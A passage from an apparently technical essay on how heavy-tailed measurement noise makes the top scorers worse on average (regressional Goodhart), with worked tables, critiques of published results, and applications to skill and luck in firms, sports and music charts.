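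If the funder knew that a review was careful, the exact-score mean would be s/2. If it knew that the review was careless, the mean would be s/101. Without that knowledge, the mean is

p(s) · s/2 + (1 − p(s)) · s/101,

where p(s) is the probability that the review was careful, given the score. Scores have variance 2 under careful reviews and 101 under careless ones, so the odds of a careful review are

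99 · √(101/2) · exp(−s²/4 + s²/202) ≈ 704 · e^(−0.245s²).

The odds are about 550 to 1 at a score of 1, even at 5.2, and about 230 to 1 the other way at 7. The threshold mean comes from the hazard rate of the score, since V is a standard Gaussian.

| Score or threshold | Chance of a careful review at that exact score | Exact-score mean | Threshold mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 99.8% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
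| 2 | 99.6% | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| 3 | 98.7% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 93% | 1.87 | 0.95 |
| 4.3 | 88% | 1.90 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 61% | 1.53 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 9% | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.4% | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The exact-score mean peaks at 1.90 near a score of 4.3, falls to a minimum of 0.08 near 7.5, and then rises by 1/101 for each extra point of score. The threshold mean starts to fall much earlier, at a threshold of about 2.9, which 2.3% of proposals reach. A proposal that scores exactly 4.3 probably had a careful review, but about three-quarters of the proposals selected at a threshold of 4.3 had careless ones, because careless reviews account for most of the scores far above the threshold.

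Every tail in this example is Gaussian, so the noise has lighter tails than an exponential distribution. The limit theorem for such noise therefore applies, and the threshold mean eventually grows without limit. But it doesn't get back to its earlier peak of 1.45 until the threshold is about 146, which roughly one candidate in 10^49 reaches. The theorem doesn't help the funder, because the mean falls sharply over the range of scores the funder will see.

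The noise in the earlier example of reviewers who favoured their friends also had Gaussian tails, but it had a second peak at ten points. Contaminated noise is symmetric around zero and has a single peak, so the funder would find no sign of favouritism. The funder also can't detect the problem from the overall variance of the noise, which is 1.99, with about half coming from the careless 1%. A funder who assumed Gaussian noise with that variance would expect a proposal that scores 7 to have a true value of 2.3, but the correct expectation is 0.08.

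Making careless reviews rarer only modestly raises the score at which a review is as likely to be careless as careful. If only one review in 10,000 were careless, that score would be 6.8 instead of 5.2. Careful reviews produce such high scores so rarely that carelessness becomes the more likely explanation even when it is very rare.

### An extreme score as evidence of a bad measurement

Contaminated noise is the simplest case of noise with unknown reliability. More generally, let each review have its own error variance τ, which varies between reviews independently of V. Given τ, the errors are Gaussian with mean 0. For a standard Gaussian V,

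E[V | S = s] = s · E[1/(1 + τ) | S = s].

The last factor is the share of the score that the funder should believe. A score far from zero makes a large τ more likely, because scores have variance 1 + τ and so are extreme more often when τ is large. The share therefore shrinks as the score rises. The expected true value rises while the share shrinks proportionally more slowly than the score grows, and falls when the share shrinks faster.

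Several of the noise distributions in earlier sections have this form. If τ has an exponential distribution, the noise is Laplace, and the share shrinks like 1/s at high scores, so the mean levels off. If τ is the reciprocal of a squared standard Gaussian variable, the noise is Cauchy, and the share shrinks like 1/s², so the mean returns to zero. If τ can take only finitely many values, the share can't fall below 1/(1 + τ_max), where τ_max is the largest of them, and the mean eventually rises along a line with that slope, though possibly only at scores that nobody will observe.

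A funder who can identify careless reviews avoids the problem by excluding the proposals that received them. In the contaminated example, the top 1% of proposals by raw score have a mean true value of 1.30. If the funder excludes the carelessly reviewed proposals and selects the same number from the rest, the mean is 1.88. For the top 0.1%, excluding them raises the mean from 0.17 to 2.38.

### When the better signal marks the worse option

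The same reversal can occur in a choice between two options. Suppose one is worth 1 and the other 0, the chooser doesn't know which is which, and each option's score is its value plus an independent standard Cauchy error. One option scores 1.62 and the other 10. A score of 1.62 multiplies the odds that an option is the better one by 2.62, while a score of 10 multiplies them by only 1.23. The odds that the lower-scoring option is better are therefore 2.62/1.23, or 2.13 to 1, a probability of 68%.

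Denrell and colleagues credit an early version of this reversal to Weibull and colleagues, who studied when choosing the option with the highest signal is always optimal. For this to hold, a version of the monotone likelihood ratio property is sufficient and essentially necessary. Cauchy errors don't have this property.

Weibull and colleagues also found that a chooser can be worse off when the available options improve. This doesn't require heavy-tailed errors. Suppose two options are worth 3 and 0, and their scores have independent standard Gaussian errors. Picking the higher score yields 2.95 on average. Raising the worse option's value from 0 to 1 lowers the average to 2.84 because the options become harder to tell apart. The chooser picks the worse one more often, and its higher value doesn't make up for the additional mistakes. According to Weibull and colleagues, this paradox can persist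 even when the chooser sets the precision of the signals optimally.

Denrell and colleagues simulated the rise and fall over time in a market of 50 competing firms, each of which kept the same luck for life. In each period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%. When luck followed a Cauchy distribution, firms that had survived 100 periods were less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20. Someone looking for firms to imitate would therefore do better to study those that had survived for a moderate time.

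This can happen even when luck changes over time. In another simulation, each firm's performance in a period was its previous performance plus a new Cauchy draw, so earlier luck stayed in the total. The share of skilled firms still declined eventually, as long as a large enough fraction of firms left in each period.

### A uniform true value with power-law noise

El-Mhamdi and Hoang plot the rise and fall for a true value V uniform between 0 and 1. The noise follows a power law with tail index 2.5, starts at a small positive minimum and varies far less than V. As selection tightens, the threshold mean climbs almost to 1, then drops sharply and returns to 0.5.

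The tail function determines the shape of the fall. Once even the best candidate needs more than the minimum noise to pass, the probability that a candidate with true value v passes a threshold t is proportional to (t − v)^(−2.5). At a threshold of 1.1, a candidate worth 1 needs noise of 0.1 and one worth 0.5 needs noise of 0.6, so the better one is 88 times as likely to pass. At a threshold of 10, they need noise of 9 and 9.5, so the better one is only 1.14 times as likely to pass.

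The scale of the noise cancels out of these ratios, so dividing every error by 100 leaves this part of the curve unchanged, although far fewer candidates reach each threshold. The mean true value is 0.88 at a threshold of 1.1, 0.64 at 2 and 0.52 at 10. Heinsalu proves a stronger result for exact scores in this range. Because V has an upper bound and the logarithm of the noise density is convex, the whole distribution of true value is worse at higher scores.

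El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that V and S become negatively correlated among the selected candidates. Candidates with lower true value need larger errors to pass the threshold, and when a power-law error exceeds a given level, the average excess is proportional to that level. Selected candidates with lower true value therefore score higher on average. With a tail index of 2.5 and a threshold of 2, selected candidates with a true value of 0 score 3.33 on average, and those with a true value of 1 score 2.67.

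For a general tail index a above 2, their Theorem 3 says that the correlation behaves like

−q^(1/a) / (√12 · (a − 1) · ε)

as the selection fraction q goes to 0, where ε is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of V. The sign and the exponent are right, but with this definition of ε the √12 should not be there, so the correlation is about 3.5 times as strong as the formula implies. It still tends to zero, because the spread of the selected scores keeps growing while the spread of true values does not.

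They call a negative correlation a "strong" Goodhart's law and describe further optimisation as harmful. This can mislead readers about the selected group as a whole. In their case of ε = 1/256, with the threshold just high enough that even the best candidate needs the minimum noise, the correlation among those selected is about −0.39, yet their mean true value is 0.999, almost the maximum. A funder would have reason not to pick the top scorer within this group, but could still be satisfied with the group overall.

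### The second rise with lognormal noise

With lognormal noise and the same uniform true value, El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not find a formula for the curve, so they computed it numerically. For ε = 1/4, the threshold mean rises, falls, then rises again to a higher level than before. They compare this to "double descent" in machine learning, where a model's error on new data falls, rises and falls again as training continues.

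The threshold mean must eventually fall back to 0.5, because lognormal noise is long-tailed and V is bounded. The hazard rate of the noise, X, also rules out a late second rise. In this setting, ln X has a standard deviation of about 0.24, and the hazard rate rises until X is about 2.4 and then falls. To pass a threshold t, a candidate needs noise of at least t − V, which lies between t − 1 and t because V lies between 0 and 1. The threshold mean therefore rises at every threshold below 2.4 and falls at every threshold above 3.4. A direct calculation gives a single peak of 0.85 at a threshold just above 3.

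| Threshold | Mean with power-law noise, a = 2.5 | Mean with lognormal noise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Rounding error probably produced the second rise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang calculated the noise tail as one half minus a number very close to one half. In standard double-precision arithmetic, the result is exactly zero once the true probability is below about 3 × 10^(−17), which here means noise above about 7.4. At a threshold of 8, every candidate with a true value below about 0.57 then drops out of the calculation. The computed mean climbs towards 1 as the threshold approaches 8.4, well above the genuine peak. (The printed formula also lacks a factor of √2. If the code did too, the false rise would start at a lower threshold.)

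They warned that approximating very small numbers had made some of their results noisy, and they left a proof of the second rise as an open question. They also replaced the continuous range of V with equally spaced points and got similar curves, but this check would not reveal the rounding error if it used the same formula for the noise tail.

They also doubted that the pattern would hold for less noisy scores. At ε = 1/16, their computed mean rose more slowly for a while and then quickly again, but never fell. The true curve does fall, but only after the threshold passes 2.7, where the hazard rate of this narrower noise peaks. The noise exceeds that level with a probability of about 10^(−57), which is far too small to distinguish from zero with their formula.

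## How extreme selection must be before the limits matter

The theorems in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describe the limit as the threshold goes to infinity, and they give no threshold at which a funder should stop. When most errors are small but the noise X has a heavier tail than true value V, a funder can get a rough answer by comparing P(V ≥ t) with P(X ≥ t). A very high score usually comes from one large term, so most candidates who pass a high threshold t are good while P(V ≥ t) is larger, and most are ordinary once P(X ≥ t) is larger. Stricter selection should therefore stop helping and start hurting near the threshold where the two probabilities are equal.

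At that threshold, the selection fraction q is roughly P(V ≥ t) + P(X ≥ t), or 2P(V ≥ t), and the corresponding number of draws is n ≈ 1/q.

The comparison doesn't work if ordinary errors are as large as the differences in true value. This is the case in the contaminated-noise example, where the funder would have to compare V's tail with the tail of the careless errors alone.

### A worked case

Let V be standard Gaussian, and let the noise be 0.1 times a Student t variable with three degrees of freedom. The noise has tail index 3 and variance 0.03, so the correlation between V and S is 0.985, which is higher than all but a few funders could expect.

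For large t, P(X ≥ t) is about 0.0011/t³. At a threshold of 4 this is 1.7 in 100,000, about half of P(V ≥ t). At 4.5 it is 1.2 in 100,000, more than three times P(V ≥ t). The two probabilities are equal at 4.17, where each is 1.5 in 100,000. Adding them, the rule puts the turning point at about one draw in 33,000. The exact share of candidates who score above 4.17 is higher, one in 22,000, because modest errors lift some candidates over the threshold.

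Since V is Gaussian with variance 1, the threshold mean equals the hazard rate of the score.

| Threshold | Candidates who pass | Mean true value | Mean if the same fraction were selected on V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 41 | 2.31 | 2.35 |
| 3 | 1 in 620 | 3.08 | 3.23 |
| 3.46 | 1 in 2,700 | 3.25 | 3.63 |
| 4 | 1 in 14,000 | 2.80 | 4.04 |
| 4.17 | 1 in 22,000 | 2.43 | 4.15 |
| 5 | 1 in 81,000 | 0.91 | 4.43 |
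| 6 | 1 in 160,000 | 0.58 | 4.58 |
| 10 | 1 in 850,000 | 0.31 | 4.92 |

A funder who keeps ten proposals out of 1,000 loses almost none of the possible gain to noise, but one who keeps only the best of 100,000 loses most of it. The mean drops by two-thirds as the threshold rises from 4 to 5.

The crossing point only roughly indicates where mean true value stops rising with score. The mean for candidates with exactly a given score peaks close to it, at about 4.0, but the mean for all candidates at or above a given score peaks at 3.46, which one candidate in 2,700 reaches. A funder who relied on the crossing point would draw about twelve times too many candidates.

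### Why the mean turns before the tails cross

Suppose that a share p of the selected candidates passed because of a large error and have V near 0, while the others have V near t. The mean is then about (1 − p)t. Raising the threshold by a small amount δ has two effects:

- The good candidates who remain are better, which adds (1 − p)δ to the mean.
- The threshold removes a proportion tδ of the good candidates but only aδ/t of the others, where a is the tail index of the noise. So p rises by p(1 − p)(t − a/t)δ, which costs the mean t times that amount.

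The gain and the loss balance when

p = 1/(t² − a).

With a = 3 and a threshold of 3.5, about eight in nine of the selected candidates are still good when the mean starts to fall. The mean falls because raising the threshold further removes so many of these good candidates.

For Gaussian V with variance 1, a better rule is to find the threshold t at which the ratio P(X ≥ t)/P(V ≥ t) rises to 1/(t² − a). In the worked case this gives 3.50, while the true peak is at 3.46.

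The next table shows how the number of draws that the crossing point implies, and the number at which the threshold mean actually peaks, vary with the noise.

| Degrees of freedom | Scale | Correlation of V and S | Tails cross at | Draws implied | Mean peaks at | Draws at the peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (Cauchy) | 0.1 | undefined | 2.18 | 34 | 1.72 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.89 | 3.10 | 520 | 2.69 | 110 |
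| 3 | 0.1 | 0.985 | 4.17 | 33,000 | 3.46 | 2,700 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.99985 | 5.70 | 84 million | 5.04 | 4 million |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.992 | 5.50 | 26 million | 4.76 | 770,000 |

The crossing point overstates the useful number of draws by a factor of 2 to about 35. The better rule comes within 0.2 of the true peak in every row.

Increasing the degrees of freedom from three to five raises the correlation only from 0.985 to 0.992 but multiplies the useful number of draws by almost 300. A funder who knows only the correlation therefore can't tell whether selecting the best of 10,000 is safe.

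### When true value has a ceiling

For V uniform between 0 and 1 and power-law noise, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule based on the correlation ρ alone. In their account, selection becomes counter-productive once the selection fraction falls below about

q = √(ρ⁻² − 1).

For ρ = 0.99 this is 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

A short calculation supports the form of the rule but changes the numbers. Let the noise be small, with mean μ and standard deviation σ_X, and take a threshold t low enough that the best candidates pass whatever their error. Given noise of x, the candidates who pass have true values between t − x and 1. Their share is 1 − t + x, and on average they fall short of 1 by half that amount. Averaging over the noise gives a selection fraction of q = 1 − t + μ and an average shortfall among those selected of

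(q² + σ_X²) / (2q).

Candidates who score exactly t have an average true value of t − μ, so their shortfall is 1 − t + μ, which is q again. The threshold mean peaks where the two shortfalls are equal, which happens when q = σ_X.

The square root in the rule is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to V's. The rule treats this ratio as σ_X, which would be right if V had a standard deviation of 1. Here it is 1/√12, so the turn comes at

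q = √(ρ⁻² − 1) / √12.

That is about 4% for ρ = 0.99, and a correlation of about 0.9994 is enough for the top 1%. (The calculation ignores errors larger than the whole range of V. With very heavy tails they push the turn to a slightly smaller fraction.)

Even the corrected rule is a poor guide to when a funder should worry, because the mean true value falls very slowly at first. With ρ = 0.99 and a noise tail index of 2.5, the mean peaks at about 0.96. It is still 0.88 when the funder keeps one candidate in 390, and 0.64 when it keeps one in 18,000.

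El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when true value also follows a power law, selection must be much more extreme before it does harm. They use density exponents of 7 for V and 3.5 for the noise, and the noise's standard deviation is 1/256 of V's. They report harm only when selection reaches about one candidate in 2²², or four million.

The crossing rule reproduces this figure only with the paper's printed formula for the smallest possible error, which mistakenly multiplies 1/256 by 6.09 instead of dividing by it. The resulting noise has a standard deviation about one-seventh of V's. With the intended noise, the tails would cross at a threshold of about 191, which one candidate in 2⁴⁴ reaches.

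The slip happens to make the two cases easier to compare. Noise of one-seventh gives a correlation of 0.99, as in the uniform example, and the noise tail index is 2.5 in both. But mean true value starts to fall at about the top 4% for uniform V and at roughly the top one in a million for Pareto V.

The difference comes from the tail of V. A uniform V cannot exceed 1, so beyond that point only a larger error can produce a higher score. A Pareto V has no upper limit, so there are better candidates at every threshold, and the turn comes only when they are rarer than errors of the same size.

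### Some limits arrive very slowly

The crossing rule relies on the single-big-jump principle, which holds only in the limit. For the total to exceed a high value x, the large term needs to exceed only about x − m, where m is the mean of the ordinary term. This raises the probability of such a total by a fraction of about m times the hazard rate at x. The principle is accurate once that product is small.

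*Second order subexponentiality and infinite divisibility* (Watanabe, 2020) gives this correction for sums of independent copies from three families. The table shows the correction for two copies, with the totals converted into probabilities.

| Distribution of each term | Relative error at total x | Error is 10% at | Error is 1% at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power law, tail (1 + x)^(−2) | 2/x | 1 total in 200 | 1 in 20,000 |
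| Lognormal (ln X is standard Gaussian) | 1.65 · ln x / x | 1 in 42,000 | 1 in 600 billion |
| Stretched exponential, tail e^(−√x) | 1/√x | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10^43 |

All three distributions are subexponential, so the same limit theorem covers them. With the power law, a sample of ordinary size reaches the range where the theorem is accurate, but with the stretched exponential, no sample will ever be large enough to reach the 1% mark.

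A numerical comparison in *Rare tail approximation using asymptotics and $L^1$ polar coordinates* (Taimre and Laub, 2018) agrees with the lognormal row. For the sum of two slightly different lognormal variables, the single-big-jump approximation comes within 1% of the true probability only when that probability is below about 10^(−10). Taimre and Laub point out that at such probabilities, errors in the model would surely outweigh errors in the approximation.

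*Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (2012) reports that for sums of about 100 lognormal terms, the error of several such approximations shrinks as the standard deviation of the logarithm grows and the tail gets heavier. Adding more terms increases the error. For n power-law terms with a finite mean, a general result in *Risk Concentration and Diversification* (2009) shows that the relative error is proportional to (n − 1)/x. A sum of ten such terms therefore has to be nine times as large as a sum of two for the approximation to be equally good.

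The limits for selection can be even more remote. Suppose V is lognormal, with ln V standard Gaussian, and the noise is lognormal with a median of 0.1 and a log standard deviation of 1.2. The noise has the heavier tail, so the threshold mean must eventually fall back to the prior mean. But the tails cross only at a threshold of 100,000, which about one candidate in 10^30 reaches. In any sample a funder could collect, nearly all the very high scores would come from high true values.

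### A distant cap on the noise

Most real quantities have an upper limit. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, list examples such as the loss on a loan, which can't exceed the amount lent, and the size of a city, which can't exceed the world's population. If errors have such a limit, their tail is lighter than exponential, and the threshold mean grows without limit when V is unbounded. This doesn't necessarily mean that a cap of any size removes the problem.

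If no error in the worked case can exceed 20, the threshold mean eventually goes to infinity instead of returning to 0. But the cap removes only about one error in seven million, so it leaves the funder's problem as it was. The mean still peaks at 3.25, and at a threshold of 6 it is 0.59 instead of 0.58. It doesn't climb back to 3.25 until the threshold reaches about 22.7, which roughly one candidate in 40 billion passes.

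An error cap below the crossing point matters. If no error could exceed 2, a candidate would need a true value of at least 2.17 to pass a threshold of 4.17, and the mean true value there would be about 4 instead of 2.43. The funder can't get this result by limiting the scores reviewers may give, since that would also hide differences between the best proposals.

A distant cap rarely shows in data. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) study estimated deaths in 72 epidemics and pandemics over about 2,500 years. They estimate a tail index of about 0.6, which would make the mean infinite if deaths had no cap. The world's population caps deaths, so the mean must be finite, but the deadliest events in their data killed something like 150 million people, far below that cap. They conclude that the capped and uncapped tails look the same in virtually all finite samples.

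A distant cap on the errors can also make averaging look safer than it is. The average of any number of independent standard Cauchy errors is again standard Cauchy, so extra reviewers don't help. A cap makes the variance of the errors finite, so their average eventually becomes Gaussian. *Financial Modeling and Option Theory with the Truncated Levy Process* describes this convergence as extremely slow and estimates that it takes hold when the standard deviation of the sum reaches the size of the cut-off. For standard Cauchy errors capped at 1,000 in each direction, that takes about 1,600 reviewers, so a funder with five gains almost nothing from the cap.

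### What a sample can show

If a funder later measures the true value of a sample of scored candidates, it can detect the crossing if many of them have passed it. If it finds no crossing, it can conclude that the crossing probably lies beyond the thresholds that many of them reach. The funder can't tell from the sample where a more distant crossing lies, or whether a cap prevents one, unless it assumes a shape for both tails.

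## Skill and luck among extreme performers

People, firms and investment funds usually perform more than once, so a later result can help to show how much of an earlier one was skill. Let a performer's result be S = V + X, where V is skill and X is luck. If skill stays the same, and the luck in the next result is independent with mean zero, then

E[next result | first result = s] = E[V | S = s].

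A plot of later results against earlier ones therefore traces the exact-score mean. If the curve rises all the way to the right, the top performers are the most skilled on average. If it bends down, average skill is highest somewhere below the top.

Skill changes over a career, and the effects of luck can last. A founder whose first company succeeded by chance has money and contacts for the second, and so can succeed again without unusual skill.

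### Lasting luck and fresh luck

Denrell and colleagues compared the two kinds of luck in their simulated market of 50 firms. In every period, new firms replaced the worst-performing 10%, and on average half of the new firms were skilled. The researchers ran each version 10,000 times and tracked the share of skilled firms over 100 periods.

If luck is lasting and follows a Cauchy distribution, the skilled share rises and then falls back to about 50%, as the theorem for long-tailed noise predicts. The share keeps rising if lasting luck is Gaussian, or if firms draw new luck each period from either distribution.

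If a firm's luck lasts, surviving many periods amounts to passing a single test with a high pass mark. If its luck is drawn afresh each period, each period is a separate test, and passing it multiplies the odds that the firm is skilled by P(X ≥ t − 1)/P(X ≥ t), where t is that period's pass mark. Under Cauchy luck, this factor is 2 when t = 1 and close to 1 when t is very high. If a firm passes ten independent tests at t = 1, as about one firm in 2,000 does, the odds that it is skilled are therefore 1,024 to 1. A single test that only one firm in 2,000 passes would need a pass mark of about 650, and 50.04% of the firms that passed would be skilled.

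The tests in the simulation are much easier, since nine in ten firms pass each one. Passing the first test raises a firm's odds only from even to about 1.03 to 1. But later tests are at least as informative, so a firm that survives 100 periods, with luck drawn anew in each, has odds better than 25 to 1.

Counting the tests passed works because an enormous result still counts as only one pass. Averaging the same results would not have worked, because an average of Cauchy draws varies as much as a single draw. If luck may be heavy-tailed, someone who judges managers or founders on repeated results should therefore look at how often they did well before their total.

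Repeated tests can still be slow to identify skill when it is rare. Suppose one fund in 100 has a 60% chance of beating the market each year and the rest have a 50% chance. Each winning year multiplies the odds that a fund is skilled by 1.2. After ten straight wins, the probability that it is skilled is only 6%, and after 30 it is 71%.

Luck can also accumulate. In the version where each period's performance is the previous period's plus a new Cauchy draw, skill enters the total once, but the scale of the accumulated luck grows in proportion to the number of periods. Later results are therefore progressively weaker evidence of skill.

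Denrell and colleagues point out that average performance in the simulated market rises even as the share of skilled firms falls, because the surviving firms have better lasting luck. An investor who buys one of these firms benefits from both its luck and its skill, so it matters little which one produced the performance. The difference matters more to a manager who copies the firm's methods, because copying reproduces only the part of performance that depends on skill.

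### When extreme success points to unusual circumstances

In some settings, one success makes the next more likely. A popular product attracts buyers, and a promoted employee gets better assignments. *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability* (Denrell and Liu, 2012) models this with a game of 50 rounds, in which a player's chance of success depends on skill and on past success. Past success matters more for some players than for others, and an observer who sees only the number of successes doesn't know how much it mattered for any of them.

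According to an account on the health site The Doctor Will See You Now, average skill in a game with five million players was highest among those with about 40 successes and declined as successes rose from there to 50. The players were presumably simulated, since the account describes each one drawing a skill level before the game started.

A simpler version shows why this happens. A player's skill is the chance of winning a round, and it varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.11 (a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 10). The rounds are independent in 99 games out of 100, and in the other game the result of the first round repeats 49 times.

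| Successes out of 50 | Average skill |
| --- | --- |
| 25 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 0.71 |
| 45 | 0.79 |
| 49 | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.52 |

Only about one player in 3.7 million would win 50 independent rounds, whereas half of the players in repeating games win all 50. A player with a perfect record was therefore almost certainly in a repeating game and needed to win only one round. In Denrell and Liu's model, the strength of the dependence between rounds varies more smoothly, so average skill declines gradually instead of dropping at the last step. As with careless reviewers, an extreme result is evidence that the measurement was unreliable. Denrell gives the same explanation on his website, saying that extreme performance indicates strong rich-get-richer dynamics.

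The argument holds only if the observer is unsure how strong these dynamics are. If everyone knows that they are strong, as in an industry where customers want whatever product other customers use, observers learn nothing new about them from an extreme result. Denrell and Liu examined this case in a later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*. In their model, consumers choose between two products based on quality and past popularity. Expected quality rises with market share at low shares, falls at intermediate shares, and rises again at high shares.

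Products with middling market shares are poor on average because strong reinforcement separates products that were chosen early from those that weren't. A good product with a poor start ends up just below the middle. A product that reaches the middle usually had an early lead, and if it stopped there, it was probably poor. The reviewers who gave ten extra points to their friends' proposals produced the same pattern, with the lowest expected true value at scores between the two groups. Here, though, the products with the highest market shares are still the best on average.

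Denrell and Liu found such a dip among action and adventure films. Average viewer ratings on the Internet Movie Database rise with cinema sales, then fall, then rise again. Studios give a few of these films large budgets and wide releases, which keeps their sales above a minimum. Dramas open in far fewer cinemas, and their ratings show no dip. This difference between the genres fits the explanation, but ratings are an imperfect measure of quality. The people who rate a film mostly chose to see it, and a wide release draws a different audience.

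Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting a very rare success can be a sign of poor judgement. Suppose that careful forecasters name only the surest cases and so predict 5% of hits, while reckless ones label a random fifth of all products as future hits and so predict 20% of hits. If both types are equally common, 80% of the people who predicted a particular hit are reckless. Their failed predictions would reveal their recklessness, but those get less attention than the hit.

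### The Clemente problem

If skill has a heavier tail than luck, an observer who has learned to distrust extreme results may estimate a truly exceptional performer's skill as too close to the average. Statisticians call this the Clemente problem, after the baseball player who started the season batting .400. The Gaussian formula predicted that he would hit .290 for the rest of the season, but he hit .346.

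Assuming a wider spread of skill would weaken the formula's correction for ordinary players as well as extreme ones. Pericchi and Perez instead change the shape of the skill distribution. A Laplace distribution limits the correction for extreme records, and a Cauchy distribution shrinks it back towards zero as records become more extreme. Both distributions correct records near the average slightly more than a Gaussian does.

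Even with these changes, the predictions from Clemente's first 45 at-bats fall well short of .346. With the scales that Pericchi and Perez fit to the 18 players, the Laplace distribution predicts an average of about .304 and the Cauchy about .312. Luck has a large effect on an average over only 45 at-bats. If all 18 players had been identical .265 hitters, the luckiest would have started at about .385 on average. Clemente's start was only a little better than that, so nobody could have told from it alone that he was exceptional.

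The shape of the skill distribution matters more, relative to chance, when the record is long. Suppose a player from the same group hit .400 over 450 at-bats. Chance would give his average a standard deviation of only .023. The Gaussian formula would predict about .36, the Laplace .385 and the Cauchy .39. A .400 average over that many at-bats would be very hard to explain by luck, yet the Gaussian formula would still cut the player's lead over the group by more than a quarter.

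Pericchi and Perez report that their heavier-tailed models have a smaller total squared error across the 18 players than the James–Stein estimator, the standard version of the fixed-share correction. This is weak evidence that skill is heavy-tailed, because statisticians proposed such models after seeing how badly the James–Stein estimator did on Clemente in the same data.

Much of the evidence for persistence in the table of players comes from one player, Clemente. The correlation between the early averages and the averages for the rest of the season is 0.35 with him and 0.13 without him. After Clemente's, the two highest averages over the rest of the season belonged to Thurman Munson, who had started at .178, and George Scott, who had started at .222.

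### Do the best stay the best?

Music charts make it possible to plot later results directly against earlier ones. Chengwei Liu, who co-developed the 2012 model, analysed 8,297 acts that appeared in the US Billboard Hot 100 between 1980 and 2008. Artists who reached the top 20 could expect their next single to get no higher than about 40 to 45. Artists who peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted position for their next single. The 2012 model predicts this downward bend, in which the second tier later does better than the first. But chart positions compress large differences in sales into single steps, and the result may depend on how the analysis treats artists whose next single never charts.

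*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviews 19 datasets covering 34,839 international top performers, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, leading chess players and renowned composers. It concludes that exceptional young performers and exceptional adult performers are largely different people. Among athletes, 82% of those who compete internationally as juniors never do so as seniors, and 72% of those who compete internationally as seniors had not done so as juniors.

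Güllich and colleagues describe the two groups as nearly 90% different. This matches the two percentages, which imply that about 12% of the people in at least one group were in both. When selection is strict, even strong persistence gives little overlap on this measure. If early and late performance were both Gaussian with a correlation of 0.7, the top 1% at the two ages would be about 84% different, and the top 0.1% would be about 91% different. So the high turnover among young athletes and chess players is compatible with quite stable ability and light-tailed luck. Also, 18% of international juniors still reach the same level as adults, which is surely far more than the share of all young athletes who do.

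Another of the comparisons is even less informative. Children in the top 1% on cognitive tests and adults in the top 5% of earners are 99% different people. If both groups come from the same population, their unequal sizes alone make them at least 80% different, and they would be 99% different if test scores and earnings were unrelated. A modest relationship would give almost the same number.

Their finding about the ranking within the adult elite is harder to explain away. Among young and less accomplished performers, better early results generally predict better later ones. Across the highest adult levels, the relationship is negative. The world's best had typically performed worse when young than the people who ended up just below them. Restricting the sample to a narrow range of high performers weakens a correlation, but under the Gaussian model the correlation would remain positive.

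Heavy-tailed luck could bend the relationship downwards, and so could the way people enter elite careers. If coaches and universities admit people either for early results or for other signs of promise, those admitted despite weak early results will tend to show more of those other signs. Güllich and colleagues favour developmental explanations. The best adults had practised several disciplines when young and specialised less, which may have helped them find the right discipline, learn better later on, or avoid the risks of early specialisation. If that is right, skill changed between the two measurements, and the early results accurately measured a skill that later mattered less. The data don't show which explanation accounts for most of the pattern.

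The equation for the next result needs a downward adjustment for funds and an upward one for founders. Investors put more money into a fund after a good run, and the same returns may be harder to earn on a larger sum, so the fund's later results can understate its skill. A successful founder attracts better staff and cheaper capital, so later results can overstate the founder's skill.

### What heavy-tailed outcomes cannot show

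Results are extremely unequal in many fields. Daniel and Todd report in *How much does performance differ between people?* that the top 0.5% of the companies funded by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, account for more than two-thirds of their total market value. If company values followed a Pareto distribution, this would mean a tail index of about 1.08. Such inequality alone does not show that a few founders are vastly more skilled than the rest, or that a few were vastly luckier.

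We can't tell which conclusion is right from the distribution of outcomes alone, because swapping the distributions of skill and luck leaves the distribution of S unchanged. If skill is Gaussian and luck is Cauchy, the swap raises the expected skill of a performer who scores 10 from 0.2 to 9.8, but a million scores, one per performer, would give the same histogram in both cases. A second result for each performer, with independent luck, would usually be enough to tell the cases apart. Performers who first scored 10 would typically score near 0 if luck is Cauchy and near 10 if skill is Cauchy.

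A heavy tail in outcomes may also come from compounding, rather than from skill or luck alone. In a 2018 simulation by Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 1,000 people with Gaussian talent all start with ten units of capital. Lucky events can double a person's capital and unlucky ones halve it. Talent in this model is whatever helps a person exploit a lucky opportunity, as Scientific American's *The Role of Luck in Life Success Is Far Greater Than We Realized* explains. Neither talent nor the number of lucky events has a heavy tail, but repeated doubling turns small differences in the number of events into very large differences in wealth. In one run, the richest person had a talent of 0.61, almost exactly average, and finished with 2,560 units.

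Someone from the highest talent band came first in only three of 100 runs, according to Silicon Canals. That band starts two standard deviations above the mean, so it contains only about 2.3% of the people and would win roughly that often if the winner were chosen by lot. The result has attracted attention as evidence that talent hardly matters, but 100 runs are too few to show a moderate advantage. If lucky and unlucky events arrive at random and at the same rates for everyone, the conditions for a monotone likelihood ratio hold, and average talent never falls as final wealth rises. The result therefore does not imply that the richest are less talented than those just below them.

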